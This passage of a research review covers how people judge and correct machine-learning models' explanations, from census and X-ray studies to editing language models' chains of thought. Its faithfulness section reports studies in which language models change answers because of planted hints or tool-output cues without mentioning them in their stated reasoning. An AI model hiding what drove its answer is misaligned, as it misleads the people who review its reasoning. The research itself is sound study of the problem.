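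Other experiments suggest that people use explanations mostly to support a conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people given written explanations followed a system's correct advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9% without explanations), but they were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants said they used the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the system was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong. Similarly, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers as correct after seeing text from language models.

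The closest evidence on how people respond to a right label with a bad explanation is second-hand. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, describes an earlier experiment in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the decision. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistakes in the text. People were more likely to question the decision when the picture and the text contradicted each other. The tendency to make sense of flawed explanations would be a problem for a dialogue about reasons, because someone who has found a charitable reading of the snow map would see nothing to correct.

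### Rating the explanation separately from the label

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, did ask people to judge the two separately. Their participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught a model to predict whether a person in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Each of the 36 people in the analysis belonged to one of three groups of 12:

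- The first group saw only the person's details and supplied a label.
- The second group also saw the model's label and said whether it was right.
- The third group also saw an explanation, which they rated and could comment on.

The explanation was a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the label, plus a bar for the "base chance", the model's starting point before any features were added. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The bars came directly from this sum, so participants who objected to a bar were objecting to something the model actually did.

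Each participant taught two models, in random order, for 20 rounds each. The early model started from two labelled examples, and the late model had received another 200 correct labels from a simulation. Participants first practised on 20 cases and could consult a sheet showing how often people with each feature earned more than $80,000.

For both models, people in the third group rated explanations higher on average when the model's label was correct than when it was wrong. This difference alone doesn't show that explanation feedback is useful, because a person who thinks a label is wrong will tend to mark down its explanation too. Ghai and colleagues therefore checked whether the ratings gave any information beyond people's judgments of the labels.

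When participants rejected the model's label, their ratings of its explanation seemed to carry extra information. Explanations got higher ratings when the label was in fact correct, especially with the late model, so a high rating may be a hint that the rejection was a mistake. The evidence is weak, though. Only 12 people supplied the ratings, and the difference had a *p*-value of 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if the ratings carried no extra information.

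Ghai and colleagues found no such difference when participants had accepted the label. They suggest that people may be less inclined to fault the explanation of a label they accept than to give some credit to the explanation of a label they reject. CAIPI asks for corrections only when a person accepts the label but faults its explanation.

However, the test only checked whether ratings separated correct labels from incorrect ones, because the census data recorded who earned more than $80,000 but not which reasons were good. A participant could have given a low rating to every bad reason behind a correct label, and the analysis would not have counted this as good judgment.

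### When the person gets the label wrong

The participants' own labels were another problem. With the late model, they matched the census in only 54% to 59% of cases, depending on the group, compared with about 50% for guessing. The cases were hard because the model selected those with its least confident predictions. Even a researcher who knew the data well matched the census only 75% of the time.

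Compared with people who saw only the model's label, people who also saw an explanation gave better labels if they had done well in the practice round and worse labels if they had done badly. With explanations, those who had done badly also agreed with the model more often when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring. Someone who knows little about the task seems to take the explanation as a reason to believe the label. Each group had only 12 people, so splitting it by practice score leaves about six on each side, and the result needs to be repeated with more people.

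Accepting a wrong prediction would do more damage in CAIPI than in ordinary labelling, because the counterexamples repeat the wrong label. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that someone earns more than $80,000, and a participant accepts this but objects to two of the features shown. With three counterexamples for each feature, the training data gains seven wrongly labelled examples instead of one. Teso and Kersting's simulated users never make this mistake because the simulation always uses the correct label.

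The three groups' models ended up about equally accurate. The early models gained 11.7 to 13.7 percentage points, and the late ones barely changed. The study shows what people want to say about a model's reasons, but it doesn't test whether saying it improves the model, because the models learned only from the labels, not from the ratings or comments.

### What people say when they object

The third group's comments are some of the best evidence on what corrections look like when people phrase them freely. Ghai and colleagues collected 258 comments over 480 trials, in which commenting was optional. About 45% had too little content to use, for example because the participant only agreed or disagreed. The remaining 142 fell into six types.

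| Type of comment | Number | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a feature's weight | 81 | Being married should count a bit less |
| Remove a feature, reverse its direction or add one | 28 | Being female shouldn't lower the prediction |
| Rank or compare features | 12 | Occupation should count for more than marital status |
| Combine features | 10 | Hours worked matter less in farming |
| Question how the features lead to the label | 6 | Everything shown points to a high income, so why is the answer "low"? |
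| Remark on changes between rounds | 5 | The weight for the same job keeps jumping around |

A correction in CAIPI lists the parts of an input that should not matter at all. Only some of the comments in the second row could be turned into such a list, so at most 28 of the 480 trials (fewer than 6%) produced a correction that CAIPI could use. The most common request was to change how much a part mattered. Neither a counterexample nor the mask in Ross's gradient penalty can express "somewhat less", because each treats a part of the input as either allowed or irrelevant.

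This isn't entirely a fair test of CAIPI. Ghai and colleagues asked an open question and did not tell participants to name irrelevant features, and an interface with a "doesn't matter" button would probably collect more usable corrections. In income data, few features are as clearly irrelevant as the snow in a photo of a wolf. But the comments were incomplete too, which a button wouldn't fix. People who commented on weights usually mentioned only one feature, and only one participant asked for a feature that the explanation hadn't shown. In the digit comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, incomplete corrections made counterexamples much less effective.

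The six questions about how the features lead to the label show another kind of noise. These participants thought the model had contradicted itself because the bars they saw all pointed towards a high income. But the base chance, which was strongly negative because most people in the data earn less than $80,000, outweighed those bars. A program that used such complaints to adjust the weights would be changing the model when the fault was in the chart.

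People can also object to a real problem but describe it incorrectly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to learn how a simulated classifier sorted line charts into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each chart supposedly showed what the classifier had used. Depending on the group, it overlapped the stretch the classifier had actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants saw the classifier's answers for 20 training charts, then predicted its answers for 20 more.

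Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even when the highlights were perfect, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some of these participants described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using. Such a person might sense that a label will be wrong but still reject the wrong part of the explanation.

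The researchers also could not have identified the people who understood the classifier by asking them, because participants' ratings of their own experience tracked their actual performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Teso and Kersting's students knew the rule and had nine pixels to look at, whereas these participants had to work out an unfamiliar rule from the display, with no everyday knowledge to help them. A specialist who reviews images would be somewhere in between, since they know what should count but not what the model is doing.

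A reviewer who doesn't object to a bad reason may come to believe it. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues on recognising architectural styles, in which people who had seen incorrect written explanations did worse at the task when they later worked alone.

### Reviewers who agree on the label but not the reason

Simulated corrections also need a single list of what should count. Natural language inference researchers have tested how far people agree on such a list. In this task, a person reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Several datasets include the annotators' free-text explanations.

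*LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations for the labels on sentence pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on the meaning of a word, noticing that something isn't mentioned, or using knowledge about how people usually behave. The study applied this scheme to 1,002 pairs, each with one agreed label and three explanations. For 613 pairs (61.2%), the explanations included more than one kind of reasoning.

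Highlighted words often hide these differences. In one example, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. If a model's explanation highlighted these words, both annotators would approve it, but for different reasons. People also highlight different words to make essentially the same point, so two corrections can look different even when the people who made them agree.

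Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Agree, Disagree, Explain*) applied the scheme to two collections in which each annotator chose a label and explained it. They scored how similar four annotators' kinds of reasoning were, with 1 meaning complete agreement. When all four chose the same label, the score was 0.76 in one collection and 0.62 in the other. In the second collection, the score was still 0.54 when the annotators split three ways over the label, so agreement on the label was a weak predictor of agreement on the reason.

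Individual habits explain part of this. In the second collection, one annotator drew on general knowledge about the world in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% and 20% for two of the others. The same four people annotated the first collection throughout, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that they also differed in how often they chose each label. If reviewers' differences were random, they would average out across corrections from many people. But if one reviewer with a strong habit supplies all the corrections, the model will learn that habit along with the task.

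A person's reasons can change too. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same five annotators judged each case twice, once with the evidence as text and once as a picture. For 170 cases, the researchers compared all 850 pairs of explanations by hand. In 157 pairs, the annotator gave the same label but a different reason. The share of such pairs is probably lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers chose the 170 cases for a shift in the pattern of disagreement between text and picture. The bandit model of Behrens and colleagues doesn't allow for a person whose standards shift.

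These figures measure the reasons people give first, not how often one reviewer would reject another's reason. Someone who says that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska may also accept the point about the sweatshirt. A task about everyday sentences also probably allows more good reasons than most tasks. But a reviewer who marks only their own reason as relevant, as the person outlining a region does in *CAIPI in Practice*, can leave out evidence that another competent reviewer would have used.

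### What giving feedback does to trust

Seeing the reasons behind a model's labels can bring people's trust closer in line with its accuracy. In the study by Ghai and colleagues, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 on average and in the late model at 2.99. The late model was about 80% accurate, while the early one was about 64% accurate even after participants taught it. Showing only the model's label did not have this effect. However, explanations made the work less satisfying for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, and more demanding for those who knew something about AI.

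Those people rated models they had taught for only 20 rounds, and most of the late model's accuracy came from the simulation. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) examined how giving feedback itself affects trust. The researchers told 153 online participants that a system was detecting human faces in photographs and drawing a box around each one. In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, including the mistakes.

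Each participant reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. About half corrected the boxes by deleting wrong ones and drawing missing ones, and they believed the system would learn from this between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this more convincing. The others only said whether each result was correct, and believed their answers went to the researchers. Within both groups, the system's accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

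Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their feedback and less if it didn't. Instead, people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effects were modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in perceived accuracy. People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

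The researchers' best guess is that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Participants who agreed with the boxes moved on quickly, while those who disagreed had to stop and redraw them. The effort may also have annoyed people. Participants had to give feedback, and the researchers note that the result might not hold when feedback is optional.

Participants gave feedback on the boxes, which are the system's answer, and saw no explanations, so we can only guess whether rejecting a reason has the same effect. If effort does make people remember faults, someone who corrects explanations will remember faults even in cases where the label was right, and will trust the model less than someone who only checks labels. That would be an improvement if the model relies on snow, but a problem if the distrust remained after the model had stopped using it. None of these studies followed people for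 long enough to find out whether it does.

Honeycutt and colleagues also asked the people who gave feedback whether the system used their information correctly. Those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly than those who saw it stay the same, even though the system used none of their corrections and the researchers had set the improvement in advance.

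## Experts reviewing a model's reasons: three case reports

Few participants in those experiments had special knowledge of the task. Specialists should be better at noticing a bad reason behind a correct label, because they know what counts as evidence in their field. In three published cases, a radiologist, a plant physiologist and chemists reviewed a system's reasons as well as its answers.

### A radiologist and 30 chest X-rays

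Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*, built a system that diagnoses Covid in two stages. Neural networks first score an X-ray for findings that radiologists have names for, such as air-space opacification, a whitish area where something other than air fills part of the lung. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, then uses the scores to label the X-ray "Covid" or "not Covid". The tests that led to the label become the written explanation. The system labelled 97.3% of 328 test X-rays correctly, but missed 7 of the 30 that showed Covid.

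A radiologist from Britain's National Health Service reviewed 30 of the test X-rays on a web page. The radiologist gave a diagnosis for each one before seeing the system's label, so the label couldn't influence it. The page never showed the true diagnosis. Baskar and colleagues later tabulated the radiologist's opinion of each label and its written explanation:

| Explanation | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure about the label |
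|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist considered 21 labels correct, but four of them (19%) came with an incomplete or incorrect explanation. A reviewer who could only mark labels would have confirmed all 21, with no way to flag the four faulty explanations.

The radiologist also found fault with the explanation for every label that seemed wrong or doubtful. That fits Teso and Kersting's view that a wrong prediction must have a wrong explanation.

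One objection concerned an X-ray that the system had labelled "not Covid". The explanation listed five findings, beginning with a low probability of air-space opacification. The radiologist wrote that the explanation "does not mention the right upper lobe air space opacification consistent with Covid".

The explanation did mention opacification, but the network had given it a low score. The tree labels an X-ray "Covid" whenever that score is above one half, so the label would have changed if the network had detected what the radiologist saw. The tree's rule was fine, so the correction should have gone to the network that scores the findings. The radiologist probably doubted this label too, so the example may not be one of the four cases with a correct label but a bad explanation.

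The system had no way to use the objection. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, point out that a model built only once will keep making the same kind of mistake on the same kind of data, which will exhaust an expert's patience. They add that the radiologist would also have to mark the opacified area of the lung, because a sentence alone doesn't give the machine an example to learn from.

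Baskar and colleagues describe PEIRS, a rule-based program from the early 1990s that interpreted chemical pathology results and showed a pathologist the rules behind each conclusion. If the pathologist rejected the conclusion or the rules, the program had to add or change a rule to agree with the correction. It started with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days. Both its conclusion and its explanation were right in about 92% of cases.

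PEIRS could be corrected this way because its explanation, like that of TEIRESIAS, was the rules it had actually run. But Srinvasan and colleagues note that PEIRS could not suggest anything its pathologist didn't already know, whereas a network trained on X-rays might.

### What the radiologist's verdicts can support

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this table. Srinivasan and colleagues treated an explanation as intelligible if the radiologist refuted it, so only the 13 faulted explanations counted as evidence of intelligibility, not the 17 sufficient ones. A year later, Baskar and colleagues translated the same verdicts into PXP tags and got 17 RATIFY, 11 REFUTE and 2 REJECT. Under the protocol's definition, only the 17 sessions with RATIFY were intelligible to the radiologist.

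The translation also required a judgment that the protocol doesn't provide for. Three X-rays had a wrong label and an incomplete explanation, which would normally mean REJECT, but they were counted as REFUTE. The AGREE function returns only yes or no, so it has no value for an incomplete explanation, which is partly right.

The radiologist also rated how useful the explanations were. Khincha and colleagues compared an attribution map from the network that detects opacification with a plain outline of the lungs. The radiologist found the map at least somewhat useful for 21 of the 30 X-rays. Of those 21, the radiologist rated the outline more useful for 8, the map more useful for 5, and the two equal for 8. The outline is the same whatever the diagnosis, so it can't explain one, and these ratings therefore don't measure whether an explanation matches the model's reason. Written explanations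 did better when compared with a plain table of the scores. The radiologist found 18 of them at least somewhat useful, preferred 13 of those to the table, and rated the other 5 equal to it.

The case shows that a working medical classifier can give a correct label with a reason that an expert rejects, and that the expert can say what is wrong with it. It doesn't show how often this happens. Of 21 correct labels, 4 had faulty explanations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 42% for the true rate. That interval ignores differences between radiologists. Srinvasan and colleagues report that a second radiologist refuted different explanations, but they don't give the results.

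The radiologist's opinion isn't a perfect standard either. In the original count by Khincha and colleagues, the radiologist was unsure about five X-rays, and the system was right about four of them. The radiologist also seems to have annotated the Covid images used to train one of the networks. If so, the system's findings would match this radiologist's more often than those of a radiologist who had no part in the training.

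### Plant disease and the growth medium

The expert's objections in the X-ray study led to no changes, but Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used a plant physiologist's objection to retrain a network in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. The network was meant to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. The researchers cut discs 2 cm wide from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a jelly that supplied the tissue with nutrients, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days.

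The data consisted of 2,410 images, 504 of healthy tissue and 1,906 of infected tissue. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Each image was hyperspectral, meaning it recorded many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. The researchers also made ordinary colour images from three of those bands. They put all five days' images of a disc in the same set, either training or test, so a network couldn't score well by recognising individual leaves.

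They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so a network that labels every leaf "infected" scores 50%. The network trained on hyperspectral images reached 99%, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM attribution maps showed that it relied on the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for infected ones, even if the leaf had obvious spots.

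The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. The network had therefore found a real difference, but it would be useless for diagnosing a plant in a field.

### From one objection to a retrained network

The physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers therefore made a mask for each image, with 0 for the leaf and 1 for everything else, and trained the network again from the same starting weights. They used the gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced, but applied it to the network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses to make its map.

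This form of correction suited what the physiologist knew. Schramowski and colleagues say that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation looks like in the early stages of the disease. The mask excluded only the agar, so the network could still use any part of the leaf.

The researchers applied one decision to the whole collection instead of having the physiologist correct the network image by image over several rounds, so they describe the interaction as simulated. One decision was enough because the shortcut was in the same kind of place in every image and a program could separate the leaf from the background.

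After retraining, the hyperspectral network's maps highlighted areas on the leaf. For infected samples, these were often small spots, including disease symptoms the network had previously ignored. The maps are weak evidence of improvement because the penalty acted on the layer they came from, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength by checking whether the maps looked right.

Their best evidence comes from altering the test images. They had no test set without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of each hyperspectral image with an average value for each band of light, taken from either the background areas of the training images or the whole images.

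| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The uncorrected hyperspectral network lost 18 points with one replacement and 49 with the other, where it did no better than guessing, so it had clearly depended on the agar. The corrected network did better on both sets of altered images, so the correction changed what the network relied on as well as its maps. As with the newsgroup classifier, the worse version had the higher accuracy on the original data.

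The corrected network still lost 8 and 13 points. It may still have depended partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have interfered with its predictions. Schramowski and colleagues warn that altered test images can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to a model's faults.

The same correction failed on the colour images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 and could not make the network ignore the background in every training run. They suggest that the hyperspectral network succeeded because much of the useful information about the leaf lay outside the visible range, so the colour network had less information to use in place of the background. An expert can correctly reject a reason and still change the model little if the data don't contain a good alternative.

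The case covers one disease, one crop and one laboratory setup. It shows that an expert's objection can change a network's behaviour on a real scientific task, but not that the corrected network would work on leaves in a field. It also does not establish how many images an expert would have to correct by hand if the shortcut's position varied or no program could outline it.

### Trust in a simpler task

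The plant paper also includes a trust study, but its participants were not plant scientists. Schramowski and colleagues recruited 106 people through Facebook and a computer science students' forum. They used the same task as Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, with the rule about the two top corners, but this time each person saw only one version.

All participants saw the same 30 images, and the learner's accuracy rose to 100% by the last ten. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlights that settled on the two top corners, and a third saw highlights that settled on the wrong pixels. After every ten images, participants rated how much they trusted that the learner had found the correct rule.

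This trust rose with accuracy in the group without explanations and in the group with correct ones. In the group with wrong explanations, it didn't change significantly, even though the learner was getting every label right by the end. This group also scored lowest on a general trust questionnaire. The result supports the earlier study of 17 students and is stronger evidence because it comes from a larger sample and separate groups.

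However, the participants knew the rule in advance and did not correct any explanations. The study therefore can't show whether the physiologist trusted the network more after the correction, or whether such trust would be justified.

### A language model in the PXP protocol

The plant physiologist made one objection, which a program applied to every image. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* tried a dialogue with several turns. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, as one of the two agents in the PXP protocol. There were 20 sessions on making diagnoses from X-rays and 20 on planning how to synthesise drugs.

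The language model generated answers and explanations, and the other agent, which could be a human expert or a stand-in such as a database, tested them. A database is a useful control because it gives the same answer each time, regardless of the model's explanation. Agreement with it is also well defined, since it means the model's answer matches the one on record.

When explanations are in ordinary language, the number of sessions that end in agreement depends on how strictly someone defines agreement as well as on the model. The timing of agreement also matters, because RATIFY in the first reply means the model's opening explanation was already acceptable, whereas agreement after REFUTE means at least one side changed its answer.

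Agreement between a chemist and the model doesn't show that the answer is good. Suppose the model proposes a way to make a compound, and a chemist objects that the second step would destroy part of the molecule. If the model replaces the step and the chemist approves, the tags are REFUTE, REVISE and RATIFY, and the session counts as two-way intelligible. The sessions with live chemists had no validation check, which would have tested the model on separate examples with known answers.

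The new plan may be better, but the chemist may have missed a fault in it, or the model may have dropped a step that would have worked, simply to comply. Only a laboratory test or a record of known syntheses could distinguish these cases. The protocol's correctness result doesn't help, because it assumes that an agent that revises its answer has improved.

Baskar and colleagues examined logs of two sessions in which a security expert rejected an explanation of an incident from a cybersecurity tool called ACUITY, and the tool built a new one. The expert ended each session by choosing "none", which could mean either that the new explanation was acceptable or that the expert had given up. They count the sessions as two-way intelligible only if "none" meant the explanation was acceptable.

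### What a validation check would add

Baskar and colleagues reinterpret drug-design experiments in which researchers gave neural networks chemists' knowledge about the structure of molecules, such as which rings and functional groups they contain. The networks predicted properties such as toxicity on 73 datasets. In this reading, the chemist opens the session by supplying the knowledge, and the machine replies REVISE if using it improves its predictions and REFUTE otherwise.

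One type of network improved on 71 of the 73 data sets and got worse on 2. Another improved on 63, stayed the same on 9 and got worse on 1. The machine's tags would therefore have marked the chemists' knowledge as refuted in 2 cases for the first network and 10 for the second. If the machine had always adopted that knowledge, every tag would have marked agreement.

This check measures whether the predictions improved, but not whether the network used the chemists' knowledge as they intended. The researchers who ran the experiments acknowledged that chemists could not understand the resulting models.

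Live sessions could include a similar check. Before a session, the experimenter would set aside compounds with known syntheses and record how many the model plans correctly. After the chemist and the model agree, the experimenter would ask about the same compounds again, with the chemist's corrections added to the prompt. If the model planned 12 of 20 correctly both times, the chemist and the model would have agreed about one compound without any sign of improvement on others. If the number fell to 9, the corrections might have done harm.

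Including the chemist's corrections matters because a conversation doesn't change a language model's weights. Unless someone carries the corrections over or retrains the model, the next session won't reflect them.

The two sets of 20 sessions can show that a language model and a tester can follow the protocol, but they are too small to show how reliably such dialogues end in agreement. Even if all 20 sessions on one task ended in agreement, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven.

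## Language models that state their reasons in words

A language model can classify an input and explain its label in words if the prompt asks for both. Given a film review, it might write that the critic enjoys the acting but finds the plot a mess, and then answer "negative". Because the explanation is in prose, the person can object in prose too, as the chemists did in the PXP sessions.

Feedback in ordinary language avoids some limits of the earlier methods. Ghai and colleagues found that people mostly wanted a feature to count for somewhat more or less, which they can say in a sentence but not by listing irrelevant parts. People can also name evidence that the explanation left out, or accept all its facts but object to one inference.

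A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its label, so a person may be objecting to a reason the model didn't use. An objection made in a conversation affects only the later answers in that conversation. If developers collect corrections and train on them, the weights change, and other people may get different answers too.

### How often the text reports the reason

Researchers usually test whether a model states its real reasons by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to one of the options. When the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, so they check whether the chain of thought, the step-by-step text the model writes before its answer, mentions the hint.

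*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight language models mention a hint in their chain of thought when it changes their answer, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same kinds of hint. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and Young's models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

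These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that invited the model to agree with a suggested answer, some of the classifiers matched each other little more often than they would have by chance.

It also matters which text the person sees. Many of these models write a long chain of thought, which a product may hide, and then a shorter answer for the user. In a keyword count, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,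 which had the best score in Young's test. Someone who read only its answers would probably seldom learn about the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) planted signs of what the user wanted either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had called, such as a document it had looked up. All 15 models were more likely to follow the preference without mentioning it when the sign was in the tool output. Prompting the models to be more open did not reliably close the gap.

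Similar problems also turn up without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that answered "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?", and gave reasoning for each answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes further cases in which the chain of thought left out important parts of the decision.

A correct label isn't much of a guide to whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. Models tended to be less certain about answers with unfaithful reasoning, though, so a reviewer with limited time might start with the least certain answers.

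*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether models predict another model's answers better when they are given that model's explanations of its own behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The two sets of findings are compatible, since an explanation can describe most of what drives a model's answers and still omit the one cue that matters in a particular case.

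*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that asking for an explanation differently will make it more honest. It asked models to edit an input so that their own label would change, then checked whether the label did change. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided the model with rationales, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, which made them more plausible, but they changed the label less often, which made them less faithful.

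Language models also make it harder to check whether an objection has worked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that standard tests of faithfulness assume that a model treats the same input the same way each time, but a language model can give different answers and explanations on repeated runs. If the label changes after a person objects, it might have changed anyway. Suppose a model calls a review "negative" in 14 of 20 runs before the objection and 13 of 20 after it. The rate has barely changed, but a single conversation in which the label flipped would look like a successful correction.

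### Finding the bad step

People have to notice an error in a chain of thought before they can correct it, and these texts can be long. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of laying out the same reasoning. The study used solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and most of the solutions contained one planted error. Each of 125 undergraduates saw ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, text shown one step at a time with coloured quantities, a listing that resembled computer code, or a graph with arrows joining the steps. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

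| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like listing | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant, so the main result is the accuracy. But nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. There is also little information about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. The scores for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because a student can't get those right by marking every solution wrong.

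The researchers also report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time, which looks like a copying mistake, though their comparisons between pairs of formats differ across the three measures. The students were checking sums well below their own level, so the study can't show whether a graph would help a radiologist find a subtle flaw in a diagnosis.

### Editing a step and continuing from it

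Once a person has found the bad step, they can point it out in the next message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Interaction* that the model often apologises, agrees that it made a mistake, and then makes the same mistake again. The faulty reasoning is still in the conversation, and the model's new answer builds on it. Two systems let the person change the reasoning itself.

Whether correcting a model's written steps helps depends on how much those steps influence its answer. If the model would give the same answer regardless of the steps, correcting them would have no effect on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and examines what the model writes next, and it links the influence of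 the steps to the difficulty of the task.

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, turn the chain of thought into a graph with one box per step. Each box carries a confidence score, which is the average log-probability of its words and tells the person which steps the model was least sure about. The person has three operations:

- Flagging marks a step as wrong but leaves it on the screen.
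- Pruning deletes a step and everything that follows from it.
- Grafting adds a step that the person has written after a step they accept.

The program then builds a new prompt from only the accepted steps and adds the person's step at the end, and the model continues from there.

In one example, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the question is how many legs there are. The model correctly calculates 9 × 4 + 31 × 2 = 98, but then adds two legs for the farmer and answers 100. The person prunes the step about the farmer, which also removes the final sum, leaving 98.

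In the test, 24 people with a background in computing or a related field used either this system, built on the model Llama-2-70B-Chat, or a comparison version that only let them accept the ordinary chain of thought or ask for a new one. People who could edit the reasoning got 91.7% of the GSM8K problems right, against 74.8% for the comparison group. They also did better on yes-or-no questions that need several facts (94.1% against 79.5%) and on 100 planning tasks (92.0% against 68.0%). They took less time on average, 285 seconds against 411, and made about two changes per problem.

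These are the researchers' own figures, and they are hard to assess. Pather and colleagues report no significance tests and don't say how many problems each person solved. They also didn't have anyone solve the problems without the model. A student who can spot a mistake in a sum can probably do the sum, so some of the improvement may come from the students' arithmetic rather than better reasoning by the model.

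Deep Interaction lets the person edit the model's chain of thought. The program compares the two versions to find the edit. It shortens the text before the edit and masks its numbers, so that the model is less likely to reproduce its first attempt. It puts the edit in bold and removes most of the text after it, because errors there may have followed from the step the person corrected. A second language model rewrites the result as compact notes, and the first model answers the question again with these notes in its prompt.

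The largest test used 20,000 hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. An answer passed only if the result and every step of the reasoning were correct. The table gives the share of questions that had passed after each round of correction.

| Method | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting in the conversation | 54.15% | 65.18% | 72.93% | 78.72% | 80.35% |
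| Editing the reasoning | 54.15% | 74.89% | 79.27% | 81.52% | 86.69% |

One round of edits repaired about 45% of the failed answers, compared with about a quarter for one round of objections. By round 3 the gap was under three percentage points, so the main advantage of editing here is that it repairs answers sooner. The "over 25%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain, not 25 percentage points.

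A program with access to the reference solutions made the corrections in this test, and a language model judged the results. The researchers also had students correct 200 very hard problems. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 right answers and the program's led to 150. This is reassuring, but the students came from leading universities. A person who doesn't know the subject may correct the wrong step, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may then follow the bad edit and produce a justification for it.

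Editing may also contribute less to the correction rate than the processing around it. On a set of exam questions, the rate fell by 10.9% when the researchers replaced the editable text with three rounds of conversation history, and by 23.3% when they removed the shortening, masking and highlighting.

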